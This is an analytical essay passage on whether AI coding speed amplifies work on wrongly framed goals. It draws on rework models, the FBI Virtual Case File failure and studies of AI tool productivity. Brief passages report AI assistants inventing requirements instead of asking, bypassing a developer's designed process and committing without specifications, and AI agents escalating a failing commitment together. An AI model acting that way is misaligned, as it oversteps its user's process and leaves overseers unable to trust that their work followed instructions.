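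### Which number matters

In a race, time matters most. If a rival is about to offer clinics a list of missed appointments, the developers would much rather discover their mistake in week 10 than in week 16, however much useless code they have written by then. A manager with a fixed budget would also rather lose ten weeks of the team's time than sixteen, unless the AI costs more than the six weeks it saves.

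Output matters when other people rely on it. In the 1990s the management consultant Kenneth Cooper built simulations of large engineering projects around this problem. In *The rework cycle*, Cooper (1993) used the term "undiscovered rework" for tasks that everyone counts as done because nobody has noticed the errors in them. The errors may go unnoticed for months or years while people build other work on them, which then has to be redone as well. Cooper's errors include ordinary bugs and miscalculations, but a wrong goal can spread the same way. If the billing team has built reports on the export and the clinics have trained staff to use it, 40 units may do much more damage than 16.

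That depends on whether AI also speeds up the undoing. If undoing a unit takes as much work as building it, and AI speeds up both equally, the team with AI needs ten weeks to undo its 40 units, while the team without AI needs 16 weeks to undo its 16. The team with AI still finishes sooner. It loses that advantage if the undoing consists of retraining receptionists, which AI doesn't speed up.

### How fast feedback and recognition would have to become

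For output on the wrong goal not to grow, B + s × (F/f + R/r) must be no more than B + F + R. B cancels, leaving

F/f + R/r ≤ (F + R)/s.

To keep AI from increasing the amount of work done on the wrong problem, feedback and recognition together must speed up at least as much as building, which in the example means shrinking from eight weeks to two. Correction comes sooner as long as feedback and recognition take less than 14 weeks, because AI has already saved six weeks of building. If they take between two and 14 weeks, the optimists are right that correction comes sooner, but the pessimists are right that more work is done on the wrong problem before then.

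| Case, with building 4 times faster | Correction time | Output on the wrong goal | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and recognition unchanged | 10 weeks | 40 units | 2.5 |
| Both twice as fast | 6 weeks | 24 units | 1.5 |
| Both four times as fast | 4 weeks | 16 units | 1 |
| Feedback unchanged, recognition takes 10 weeks | 16 weeks | 64 units | 4 |

A fourfold speed-up may be generous. *Academia x Industry* (2026) uses a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft developers, who spent about 44% of their time on coding, testing and similar tasks. Making those tasks ten times faster would make the whole job only 1.66 times faster. With s = 1.66, the example gives a correction time of about 12.8 weeks and a ratio of 1.33, so the two views would differ less. AI now also does some of the planning and communication in the other 56%, which would raise s above 1.66.

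The equation also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies similar arithmetic to chip design, warns that real workflows overlap, and that faster work saves no time if it then has to wait for a scheduled review. Overlap can help a good deal. If the developers show a receptionist a crude export in the first week, B is one week, even if the finished product takes eight.

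*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a more elaborate model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires. It includes the effort of specifying, checking and correcting the work, but assumes that people know what they want. Liang acknowledges that this assumption is often false, because people discover some of their preferences only when they react to a proposal. The clinic model starts with a case where the assumption is false.

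### When recognition slows down

So far r has been at least 1 in all but the last row of the table. There are reasons to think it could be lower.

One is the reviewer overload that Murphy described. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team whose reviewers check AI drafts as they arrive. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the time the reviewers are busy. If ρ rises from 50% to 90% and the drafts are otherwise similar, the wait becomes nine times as long. If the number of drafts doubles from the same starting point, the queue grows without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that overloaded reviewers who sensibly weigh the value of their time will check fewer drafts, and less thoroughly. People who read customer feedback may have to ration their attention in the same way.

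Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, saw something similar among engineers under schedule pressure. Asked about a standard analysis of how a product might fail, one engineer said, "We just don't have time to do it." In a chip project they studied, the team appeared to have completed 79% of the work by the original 34-week deadline. Then tests of two successive prototypes revealed major problems, and the project took 81 weeks.

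Sunk work is another possible reason. Suppose the developers need one week of recognition for every three units they have built when the feedback arrives. Without AI they have 12 units by then, so they still take four weeks. With s = 4 they have 24 units and take eight weeks, which brings the correction time to 14 weeks and the output to 56 units. In general,

T = 8/s + 4 + (8 + 4s)/3.

The time until the developers correct their goal is shortest when s is about 2.4. It is back to 16 weeks at s = 6, and at s = 10 it is almost 21 weeks, longer than without AI.

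But suppose their attachment grows with the weeks they have spent rather than the units they have built. With s = 4, feedback arrives after six weeks instead of twelve, so recognition takes two weeks instead of four, and the correction time falls to eight weeks.

The research on sunk costs slightly favours the second version. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined results from many experiments and surveys. Past spending had a moderate effect on decisions about whether to continue a project, averaging 0.44 standard deviations, and the effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment. AI shortens that time. But the studies were about sunk money, mostly in hypothetical scenarios, and not about large amounts of work made for almost nothing. Roth and colleagues also say that researchers still need to separate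 the effects of time and money.

*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) suggests a third possibility. The paper uses a survey of information-systems auditors to compare projects that continued when an auditor thought they should have stopped or changed direction with projects that did not. The best predictor of continuing was whether the person in charge talked about being too close to the end, or having come too far, to quit, and it classified over 70% of projects correctly. An AI-built product can look almost finished within days, so this feeling may now set in much earlier.

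AI systems may increasingly recognise wrongly framed problems themselves, and they may not share these habits. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the role of a financial executive. When a division it had chosen to fund did badly, the model gave that division an average of only $4.65 million of the next $20 million. But when two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99% of trials. The study tested one 2025 model in one business scenario, so it is mainly a reason to test AI systems in the arrangements people use.

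### Several framings at once

A team that builds five times faster can also build for five framings of the problem in the time one used to take. Suppose each framing has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 67%. If all five rest on the belief that receptionists need some kind of file, they are right or wrong together, and the chance stays at 20%.

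Most real cases are somewhere in between. One simple way to model them is to suppose that the five framings stand or fall together with probability c and are otherwise independent. The chance that at least one is right is then

0.2c + 0.67(1 − c),

and c is also the correlation between any two of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. Framings with that correlation would include a right one about 49% of the time.

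*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel attempts when it is very uncertain which option is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI makes software prototypes much cheaper, but not necessarily cheaper relative to the work that follows.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40% chance of being a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two side by side reduces this to $88 million and about 51 months. Scherer adds an option Nelson left out, building up to three prototypes one after another and stopping at the first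 good one. Its expected cost is only about $80 million, but it takes almost 66 months. So the fastest plan and the cheapest plan can differ, though they were the same in the clinic example.

In Nelson's example, the test always shows which design is good. A product team often has no such test. If it picks one of its five framings at random, its chance of being right is again 20%, whatever the correlation.

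An experiment with a small language model and school mathematics problems happens to start from almost the same number. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), the model's single answers were right 21% of the time. When it gave 32 answers to each problem and a perfect checker chose among them, it scored 77%. (If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have been right more than 99% of the time, but the model tended to fail repeatedly on the same problems.) Choosing the most common answer gave 46%. A checker that looked only at whether the answer was in the correct format gave 21%, so the 31 additional answers did not improve accuracy.

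Many product reviews measure the wrong thing, and repeating the review may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool that judge again, and other judges too. For example, a receptionist who is sure she wants a spreadsheet may approve the best of five spreadsheets every time, even if she needs something else.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

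The results depend heavily on the sizes of F and R, and the available figures don't measure either cleanly. In a companion article from 1993, also called *The Rework Cycle*, Cooper reported that teams typically took a quarter to three-quarters of the originally scheduled design time to discover errors. For an eight-week plan, that would be two to six weeks. These figures cover all kinds of errors, and Cooper admits that smoothly running projects rarely call in consultants. Wrong goals may well take longer to discover than faults such as short circuits, because a test can't show that nobody needs the product.

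Keil and colleagues' survey gives much longer times. Its respondents estimated that 30% to 40% of projects continued for some time after they should have stopped or changed direction. The delay averaged 21 months in those projects and was at least 15 months in half of them. Some of these projects had the right goal but were badly over budget. If recognition took 15 months, or about 65 weeks, in the clinic example, building four times faster would bring the correction forward only from week 77 to week 71. Output on the wrong goal would rise from 77 units to 284.

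AI may affect each of these steps differently. If clinics review their missed appointments once a month, faster coding won't shorten the wait for the next review, though an AI system that reads a year of support emails might find the problem before then. Recognition could speed up a great deal if AI systems question goals unprompted, or slow down if they help people explain away bad results.

The team may also never recognize its error, as with the errors Kimball thought nobody had corrected. In that case T has no value, and the team continues until something else stops it. If the clinic developers have money for a year, they work on the wrong goal for the whole year either way, building 52 units without AI and 208 with it. The amplification ratio is then the full 4.

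## How software projects found wrong requirements before AI

Whether faster building helps or hurts depends on how often teams start with the wrong goal and how long they take to notice. Software engineers argued about both for decades before AI could write code, and the figures they quoted most often don't settle either question.

In its first CHAOS report, published in 1994, the research firm Standish Group classed 16% of software projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as failed. By 2004 the reported success rate had risen to 29%. Most papers announcing a "software crisis" rely on this one source, according to a critical article in Communications of the ACM.

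Standish counted a project as a success if it finished on time and on budget with every feature in its original specification. The clinics' spreadsheet export could have met that definition, but not if the developers had learned halfway through that the receptionists needed a list of missed appointments and taken three extra weeks to build one. The CHAOS figures measure how closely projects kept to their first plan, which a team usually has to abandon to correct a wrong goal.

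Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions of project success to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and got results that bore no relation to how the organisations were doing. In a talk with the same title, Eveleens (2009) described three of these organisations. One had a median error of 233% in its cost forecasts, yet 67% of its 867 projects counted as successful, because managers who wanted to stay within budget had padded their estimates. Another had a median error of 12% and a success rate of 59%, since its forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high. The third tended to be optimistic about schedules, and had a median error of 21% and a success rate of 5.8%.

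Surveys about requirements give more direct evidence of the causes. In the NaPiRE surveys (short for "Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), companies report their problems with requirements and the consequences. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) uses answers from 228 companies in ten countries to study which problems contribute to project failure. Among the 74 Brazilian organisations in *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017), 42% cited incomplete or hidden requirements as a critical problem, and the same share cited requirements that were too abstract. *Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems* (2016) also lists hidden requirements and poor communication among the worst problems.

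A hidden requirement may be a framing error, as when nobody mentions missed appointments, or a forgotten detail in a sound plan, and the surveys' categories don't distinguish the two. Companies can also report only the hidden requirements they eventually found, the same problem Kimball had with his own anecdotes. So the surveys are decent evidence that people often get requirements wrong, but they don't measure the error rate or how long the errors last.

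### What it costs to find out late

Some requirements errors go unnoticed until engineers put the whole system together. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors found during integration and system testing of the software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz found that such errors arose most often because people had misunderstood how the software would interact with the rest of the system, or because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, in which case code that followed them exactly could still endanger the mission.

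These errors were small compared with choosing the wrong mission, and the engineers caught them before they could do harm in flight. Testing the assembled system gave them feedback that checking each part against its specification could not. But Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that spacecraft teams go on discovering requirements after deployment, so testing does not reveal them all.

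The usual argument for finding wrong requirements early goes back to Barry Boehm, who reported in the 1970s that an error becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a project. On large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software reached its users, though it rose less steeply on small ones. Changing one sentence of a specification late in a project may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual. If the cost really does rise like that, a wrong goal that nobody notices for a year could be ruinous, and slow, careful specification would be well worth the time.

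Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation of this claim to Boehm's 1981 book or his related work, but could no longer get the original data. A 2004 report on NASA projects had listed nine studies of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data. Four were fictitious examples and another was a pen-and-paper exercise.

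They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each defect entered the product and when they removed it. For defects that came from the requirements, the median time to deal with one was 13 minutes in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing (which checks small pieces of code separately), 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. These differences were not statistically significant. Only one comparison in the whole dataset was significant, and in that case the median time merely tripled, from 8 minutes to 24.

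This is strong evidence against a universal law, but much weaker evidence about wrong goals. Menzies and colleagues counted any change needed to correct a finished piece of work as a defect, and about a quarter of these changes were to documentation. Their data stop before delivery, so they exclude anything that only customers would have noticed. If an export should have been a list of missed appointments, building the right product would take longer than 33 minutes.

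The projects were also short, with a median of 61 days and six people, and all of them used a method designed to catch mistakes early. Two of the paper's four authors disclose that they worked for the institute that developed the method. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported less reassuring figures for large projects, where fixing a defect after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early, but they did not supply the underlying data. But on a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice the effort of later changes.

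Cooper's account of rework fits most of this evidence, since six people can't build much on a mistake in two months. But the evidence doesn't establish that account, because none of these studies measured how much work had been built on each error.

### Ideas that failed when someone tested them

Companies with websites used controlled online experiments, or A/B tests, to get outside feedback quickly and count the changes that failed. In an A/B test, the company randomly shows each visitor either the existing page or a changed version, then compares the two groups on a measure of success, such as purchases or repeat visits. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference almost certainly comes from the change.

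Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on such experiments, reported that about a third of the ideas tested there improved their target measure, a third made no detectable difference, and the rest made things worse. At Bing, which engineers had already optimised heavily, 80% to 90% of ideas failed. Someone had thought each of these ideas worth building. These figures roughly agree with Cagan's one in five for project-model work, but they come from measurements.

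Suppose a team has thirty ideas and, in line with Kohavi's proportions, ten would each raise sales by 1%, ten would each lower them by 1%, and ten would have no effect. If the team releases all thirty untested, it gains about nothing, even if it works three times as fast. If it tests them and keeps only the ten good ones, it gains about 10%, and tripling its speed would help a great deal if its testing kept up.

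Experiments also reduce the need to guess which ideas deserve attention. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a 2012 proposal to change how Bing displayed ad headlines. The change would have taken an engineer only a few days, but it was one of hundreds of proposals and managers considered it a low priority, so it was delayed. When an engineer eventually tested it, revenue rose by 12%. People who are optimistic about faster building could fairly cite this case, since a company that can build every small idea doesn't need its managers to guess correctly.

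But most of these ideas were changes to an existing product, and an idea can fail because someone carried it out badly. More importantly, an A/B test can show very quickly that a feature doesn't improve the chosen measure of success, but people have to find out some other way whether that measure is the right one. If the clinic developers had tested a larger export button and counted exports, the change might well have increased exports, and the receptionists would still have had no list of missed appointments.

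The method also needs many users and a change that is easy to reverse. Bing could try an idea on a fraction of its visitors and withdraw it. The FBI was replacing the system that held its investigative records. It planned for everyone to log off the old system on a Friday and log on to the new one on Monday, with no way to switch back.

### The Virtual Case File

The old system, Automated Case Support, was already antiquated when it arrived in 1995. Agents navigated its menus with function keys, and some saw little use for it except as an index. In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to put a web interface on it and four other programs, as part of its Trilogy modernisation programme. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization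 Project* (2005), one project manager said that the bureau's IT managers had assumed these five programs would help agents, without objectively evaluating what agents needed. The FBI replied that they were the programs agents used most.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two FBI officials, Robert Chiaradio and Larry Depew, concluded that a friendlier interface to the old programs would not make agents more effective. The bureau dropped the interface in December 2001, after six months and $1.2 million. It asked SAIC instead for a new system, the Virtual Case File, in which agents would create, approve and search their files electronically. The correction was relatively fast and cheap, but it may have been too sweeping. The FBI later built a web interface for the old system anyway, as a stopgap, which cut the steps needed to operate the system from 12 to 3.

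The new goal lasted 38 months. Within months of Trilogy's launch, internal reviewers had warned that nobody had documented its requirements. In September 2002 an outside committee advised the FBI to draw up an overall plan of its systems and to give up the weekend switch. The committee's chairman later said the bureau had ignored both for well over a year.

*Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (Goldstein, 2005) describes another early warning. Matthew Patton, a security engineer at SAIC, read the 800-page requirements document in the autumn of 2002 and thought its writers were deciding where to put buttons before they knew what the system was for. After his supervisor told him to calm down, he posted his concerns on an internet forum. Sherry Higgins, who managed Trilogy for the FBI, reported him to the bureau's security division. She maintained that the post was untrue and sensitive, while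 he said it was merely unflattering. The FBI denied him the clearance he needed, and he left that November, the same month the FBI and SAIC agreed on the requirements.

SAIC then showed agents pieces of the program as it wrote them, much as advocates of prototypes recommend. The agents asked for roughly 400 changes in a year. Rick Reynolds, a vice president at SAIC, told IEEE Spectrum that agents would look at the code and say, "That isn't what I meant." But SAIC had priced the work on the assumption that changes would be minor, and it had eight teams programming in parallel to meet the deadline. When the FBI asked for a trail of links showing how a user had reached each screen, all eight teams had to add it. The agents' feedback came quickly, but it mostly led to adjustments of the existing plan.

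According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), an FBI official later told investigators that problems in March and September 2003 could each have been an occasion to end the project. The contract had no checkpoints for ending it and no criteria for accepting or rejecting the finished software.

SAIC delivered the first version on 13 December 2003, and the FBI refused it, citing 17 deficiencies. SAIC replied that some of these were new requests, not faults in what the FBI had ordered. By the House investigators' count, an arbitrator divided the 17 deficiencies into 65 smaller issues and ruled that 20 were changes to the requirements and that SAIC had to fix the rest. The arbitrator therefore formally separated SAIC's errors from errors in the FBI's order. But the issues were matters like renaming the "State"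 field "State/Province/Territory", and the arbitrator's job did not include asking whether the FBI needed a different system.

In March 2004 FBI staff took imaginary cases through the software from opening to closing and found about 400 more problems. They kept the list from SAIC because they didn't want the contractor to think the list was complete. That same month the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, told senators that the system would be in place by the summer, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General told the Senate that it doubted the schedule.

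In May a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported that the modernisation was "not currently on a path to success". The committee also noted that the design of the Virtual Case File was well under way before the FBI expanded its intelligence work, and strongly advised against using it as the foundation for counterterrorism analysis. This is probably the clearest framing error in the story, since the FBI had rushed the project because of a terrorist attack.

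The FBI stopped most of the work in June 2004. An independent review in January 2005 recommended discarding the software, and the bureau ended the project on 8 March. It had committed $170 million, of which $105 million went on code it could not use.

The FBI and SAIC spent about 11 of the 38 months defining requirements, 12 doing most of the programming and 15 deciding what to do with the result. If SAIC had programmed four times faster and nothing else had changed, the project would have ended nine months sooner, after 29 months.

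### Why stopping took so long

Escalating commitment is an obvious possible explanation. In a 1976 experiment that Barkett and colleagues later adapted for an AI model, Barry Staw had business students play an executive. Some students chose which division to fund, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen it. When the division did badly, the students who had chosen it gave it more of the next round of money than those who had inherited the choice. Staw attributed this to people trying to justify their earlier decisions.

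That can't be the whole explanation at the FBI, where the decision-makers kept leaving. The inspector general counted 15 different key IT managers on Trilogy after November 2001, including five permanent or acting chief information officers. Zalmai Azmi, who finally rejected the software, arrived in late 2003 and had no part in ordering it, which fits Staw's account. But several newcomers before him had let the project continue.

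Keil and colleagues also tested ideas from three theories other than the completion effect, the feeling of being too close to the end to quit, and found some support for each. One was self-justification, as in Staw's experiment. Another was prospect theory, which holds that people facing a sure loss will gamble to avoid it. Several officials told the House investigators that the FBI ran a last trial of part of the system only because it felt it had to deliver something. Yet the bureau declined SAIC's offer to complete the first delivery for another $56.5 million, a gamble that prospect theory would have predicted it to take.

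The remaining theory is that people who run a project for someone else know more about it than their superiors do and may gain from keeping it going. Much of the record fits this. The contract reimbursed SAIC's costs, so more work meant more payment. The FBI's project managers reported to lower and lower levels of management as development went on. Mueller said no when Higgins asked whether anyone had told him what speeding up Trilogy would cost. Route Fifty's *Senators fume as FBI admits Trilogy foul-ups* (2005) reports that Senator Patrick Leahy demanded to know in February 2005 why the FBI hadn't mentioned these problems when senators asked about them the previous May.

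The completion effect may also have played a part. FBI staff considered the 17 deficiencies fixed by 7 March 2004, and Mueller made his optimistic forecast on 24 March. A single case can't show which cause mattered most, but this one shows that recognition can come long before correction. Patton had recognised a serious problem by October 2002, and so had the outside committee, but neither could stop the project. In the clinic model, recognition would have to mean that someone with the authority to change the goal had accepted that it was wrong.

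Itamar Simonson and Staw found experimentally that people invested less in a failing course of action if they had set a minimum target in advance, or if they expected others to judge how they had made their decision rather than how it turned out. An A/B test sets such a target almost automatically. At the FBI, stopping became easier once the bureau had a price for finishing, an outside review, and a study of commercial products that could do much of the job.

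The FBI made its last trial of the Virtual Case File easier to stop by setting acceptance criteria and checkpoints at which it could end the work. It asked SAIC for one part of the system, which let agents send reports to their supervisors for electronic approval. SAIC delivered everything it had promised, and the trial cost about $17 million. About 250 people in New Orleans and at headquarters then tried the software, and some 70% saw more deficiencies than benefits. They still had to print, sign and file every form for the paper records, so the software added to their work. The FBI chose not to spend a further $22.7 million to give it to everyone else. It had learned in about three months of use that electronic approval was of little help until the records were electronic too.

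## What AI coding tools have changed in software projects

AI coding tools have been in wide use long enough for researchers to measure their effects on real projects. Developers build considerably faster with them, but the work seems to reach users only somewhat faster. There is much less evidence on whether anyone realises sooner that a project has the wrong goal.

### How much faster developers build

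In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI sped up experienced developers at all. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

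That result is now mostly of historical interest. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and concluded in February 2026 that it could no longer rely on the design. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, since the missing people and tasks are the ones AI was likely to help most.

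Neither trial could have shown much about wrong goals. The developers wrote down each task before random assignment, so METR measured how quickly they finished tasks they had already chosen.

Company records suggest bigger gains. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it becomes part of the product. The monthly average of merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated the gain from a developer's own AI use at about 1.5 times. Some of the remaining increase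 may come from AI, but they can't tell how much.

He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Even a doubling is only half the fourfold speed-up in the clinic model. If building were twice as fast and nothing else changed, the developers would correct their goal after 12 weeks instead of 16, but they would have built 24 units on the wrong goal instead of 16. Some organisations seem to gain nothing. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an August 2026 study by the consultancy McKinsey in which 25% of organisations at least doubled their productivity and 30% saw it fall.

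### From code to users

Users can't react to code until it is released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether releases increased as much as coding did, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store their code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, supplied some of the usage data. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (small saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

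Developers make 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, or about 2.2 times as many commits per release. They may therefore now do roughly twice as much work between chances for outside feedback, as the pessimists would predict. The figure is crude, because many web services change without a formal release, and a team can show somebody a prototype without releasing anything. Developers can also get feedback that GitHub doesn't record, for example by sitting beside a receptionist for an hour.

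Some of the delay comes from review. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size.

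This is close to what Murphy described, although a reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code. Code review was never a good way to catch framing errors, but reviewers occasionally ask what a feature is for, and one who leaves no comments hasn't asked that in the review.

CircleCI, which sells a service for automatically building and testing code, reported a similar backlog across 28 million automated runs. According to a commentary published by O'Reilly, total runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main version of its code fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. CircleCI would benefit if customers decided they needed better build systems, but an Anthropic engineering director similarly said in June 2026 that verification, review and security had replaced coding as her team's bottlenecks.

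Google's DORA programme surveys software teams every year about how they deliver code. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that by the 2024 report, organisations' delivery speed and stability were already getting worse, even though most people expected AI to make individuals more productive. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, summarise the 2025 report, which put AI adoption at about 90% and described AI as a multiplier of a company's existing engineering ability. If so, a company that is good at finding out what its users need would gain a lot, and one that isn't would build more of the wrong thing. DORA's usual measures can't test this. Lead time for changes, for example, ends before any user has responded.

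### Weak requests that pass into code

Stolze and Strässle interviewed five practitioners, one of whom became a co-author, and surveyed 50 computer science graduates. One interviewee, a software architect and chief technology officer, estimated that reviewing an AI-written feature by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. The estimate doesn't compare work with AI to work without it. If generating a feature takes an hour and reviewing it takes four, the team may still finish days sooner than it would have without AI.

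The same architect made a point that bears more directly on wrong goals. In his experience weak specifications now produce weak code because the models don't push back as an experienced engineer would. He reckoned that two-thirds of his team's time goes into refining the specification. If the model won't ask what the clinics' export is for, somebody else has to think of asking. (How models respond to flawed requests is something researchers can test directly, and have.)

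*Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in two systems that a small team built with AI. One was a platform where several organisations' projects had to stay separate. The generated code tended to ignore that requirement unless the prompts spelled it out, and early database queries could have let one project read another's data. The team caught this because it had written the requirement down before starting and could check the code against it. That check would not have caught an unwritten need like the receptionists'.

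In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them. The survey asked when AI tools fail most in handling requirements, and the most common answer, ticked by 59.1%, was when requirements are ambiguous. Eleven of the 20 interviewees said that AI sometimes made assumptions when a request was unclear. One described an assistant that invented a set of subscription tiers without asking what the free one should include. Another interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't looked at every file.

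Reports like these are good evidence that the problem exists and that developers recognise it, but much weaker evidence that AI has made it worse. The question was worded on the assumption that the tools fail, respondents could tick several answers, and there was no comparison group working without AI. Hidden and abstract requirements already ranked high in surveys before AI. Like Kimball's anecdotes, the reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Any quantities people estimate may also be wrong, since participants in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI affected their working time by about 40 percentage points.

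### Minutes in one case, months in another

The clearest account of a wrong requirement in AI-assisted work comes from a single-developer project. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes how Weber built an exam-grading system without writing any code by hand. An AI model proposes a score for each answer, and the teacher accepts or changes it. The first version took three working days to build, and Weber used it to grade a real exam with 27 students.

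On the third day she added a report for students to read when they came to discuss their grades. Her acceptance criteria called for a checkbox for each grading criterion, and the assistant built that. The report passed its tests, but when she looked at it she realised that the students needed readable feedback. She had that after two revisions, which took minutes each. Weber and colleagues conclude that for needs people can't easily put into words, building something and reacting to it now takes less effort than specifying it in advance.

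This is what the optimists hope for, and it worked because all three steps of correction were short. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so she didn't have to wait for feedback and knew at once what was wrong. In the clinic, the equivalent would be a receptionist who builds the export herself and notices, the first time she uses it, that she is scrolling past everyone who turned up. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may shrink when someone other than the builder judges the result. The mistake was also small, and Weber's case didn't test whether the university needed an AI grading system at all.

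Even in these conditions, Weber didn't always use the checks she had, though they were reliable and took little effort. For most of the fifth day she didn't use them properly. The assistant went ahead without following the process she had designed, and only five of 39 code commits came with a written specification. She then changed the system so that the assistant could no longer write directly to the main version.

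One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees, an engineering manager, described the opposite outcome. AI-generated changes built up in a project for several months without enough people to review them. By the time the problems became visible, the team had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature. He thought that without AI the team would not have generated so much code, and "maybe we would have noticed earlier". His account fits the pessimists' claim, but he was guessing about what would have happened without AI, and the feature failed because of its architecture, so users may have wanted it all along.

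### Defects and unwanted features

Researchers have studied defects in AI-written code far more than whether anybody wanted the code. The results on defects conflict. Stolze and Strässle cite an analysis of 302,600 commits that AI tools had helped write, in which quality problems persisted and accumulated. They also cite an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily other developers could later build on code written with and without AI. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly as output doubled.

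These are all measures of execution errors. Developers have little reason to undo a change that causes no trouble, even if nobody uses it.

To judge the pessimists' bolder claim, we would need to know whether a smaller share of what people build now turns out to be useful. Two studies suggest that this may be happening.

Demirer and colleagues found that more new applications have appeared since mid-2025 in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, while little changed on SourceForge. But the total use of new applications in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four platforms, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra applications may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies build for their own staff or sell to other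 businesses, which would include anything built for the clinics.

The other hint comes from a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Someone who completes three times as many tasks and produces twice the value produces, on average, two-thirds as much value per task. METR suspects that people take on tasks that AI has made easier, such as a researcher building an interactive dashboard that doesn't matter much to the project. The clinic developers' charts and filters would be the same kind of work.

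Neither hint is strong. The survey's participants were far from a random sample, and METR's staff, who knew how badly people had misjudged their speed before, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Doing a less valuable task can also be sensible if it takes ten minutes. In a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, also cited in the O'Reilly commentary, 27% of AI-assisted work was work that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of it was probably useful exploration, and some was probably work nobody had thought worth prioritising.

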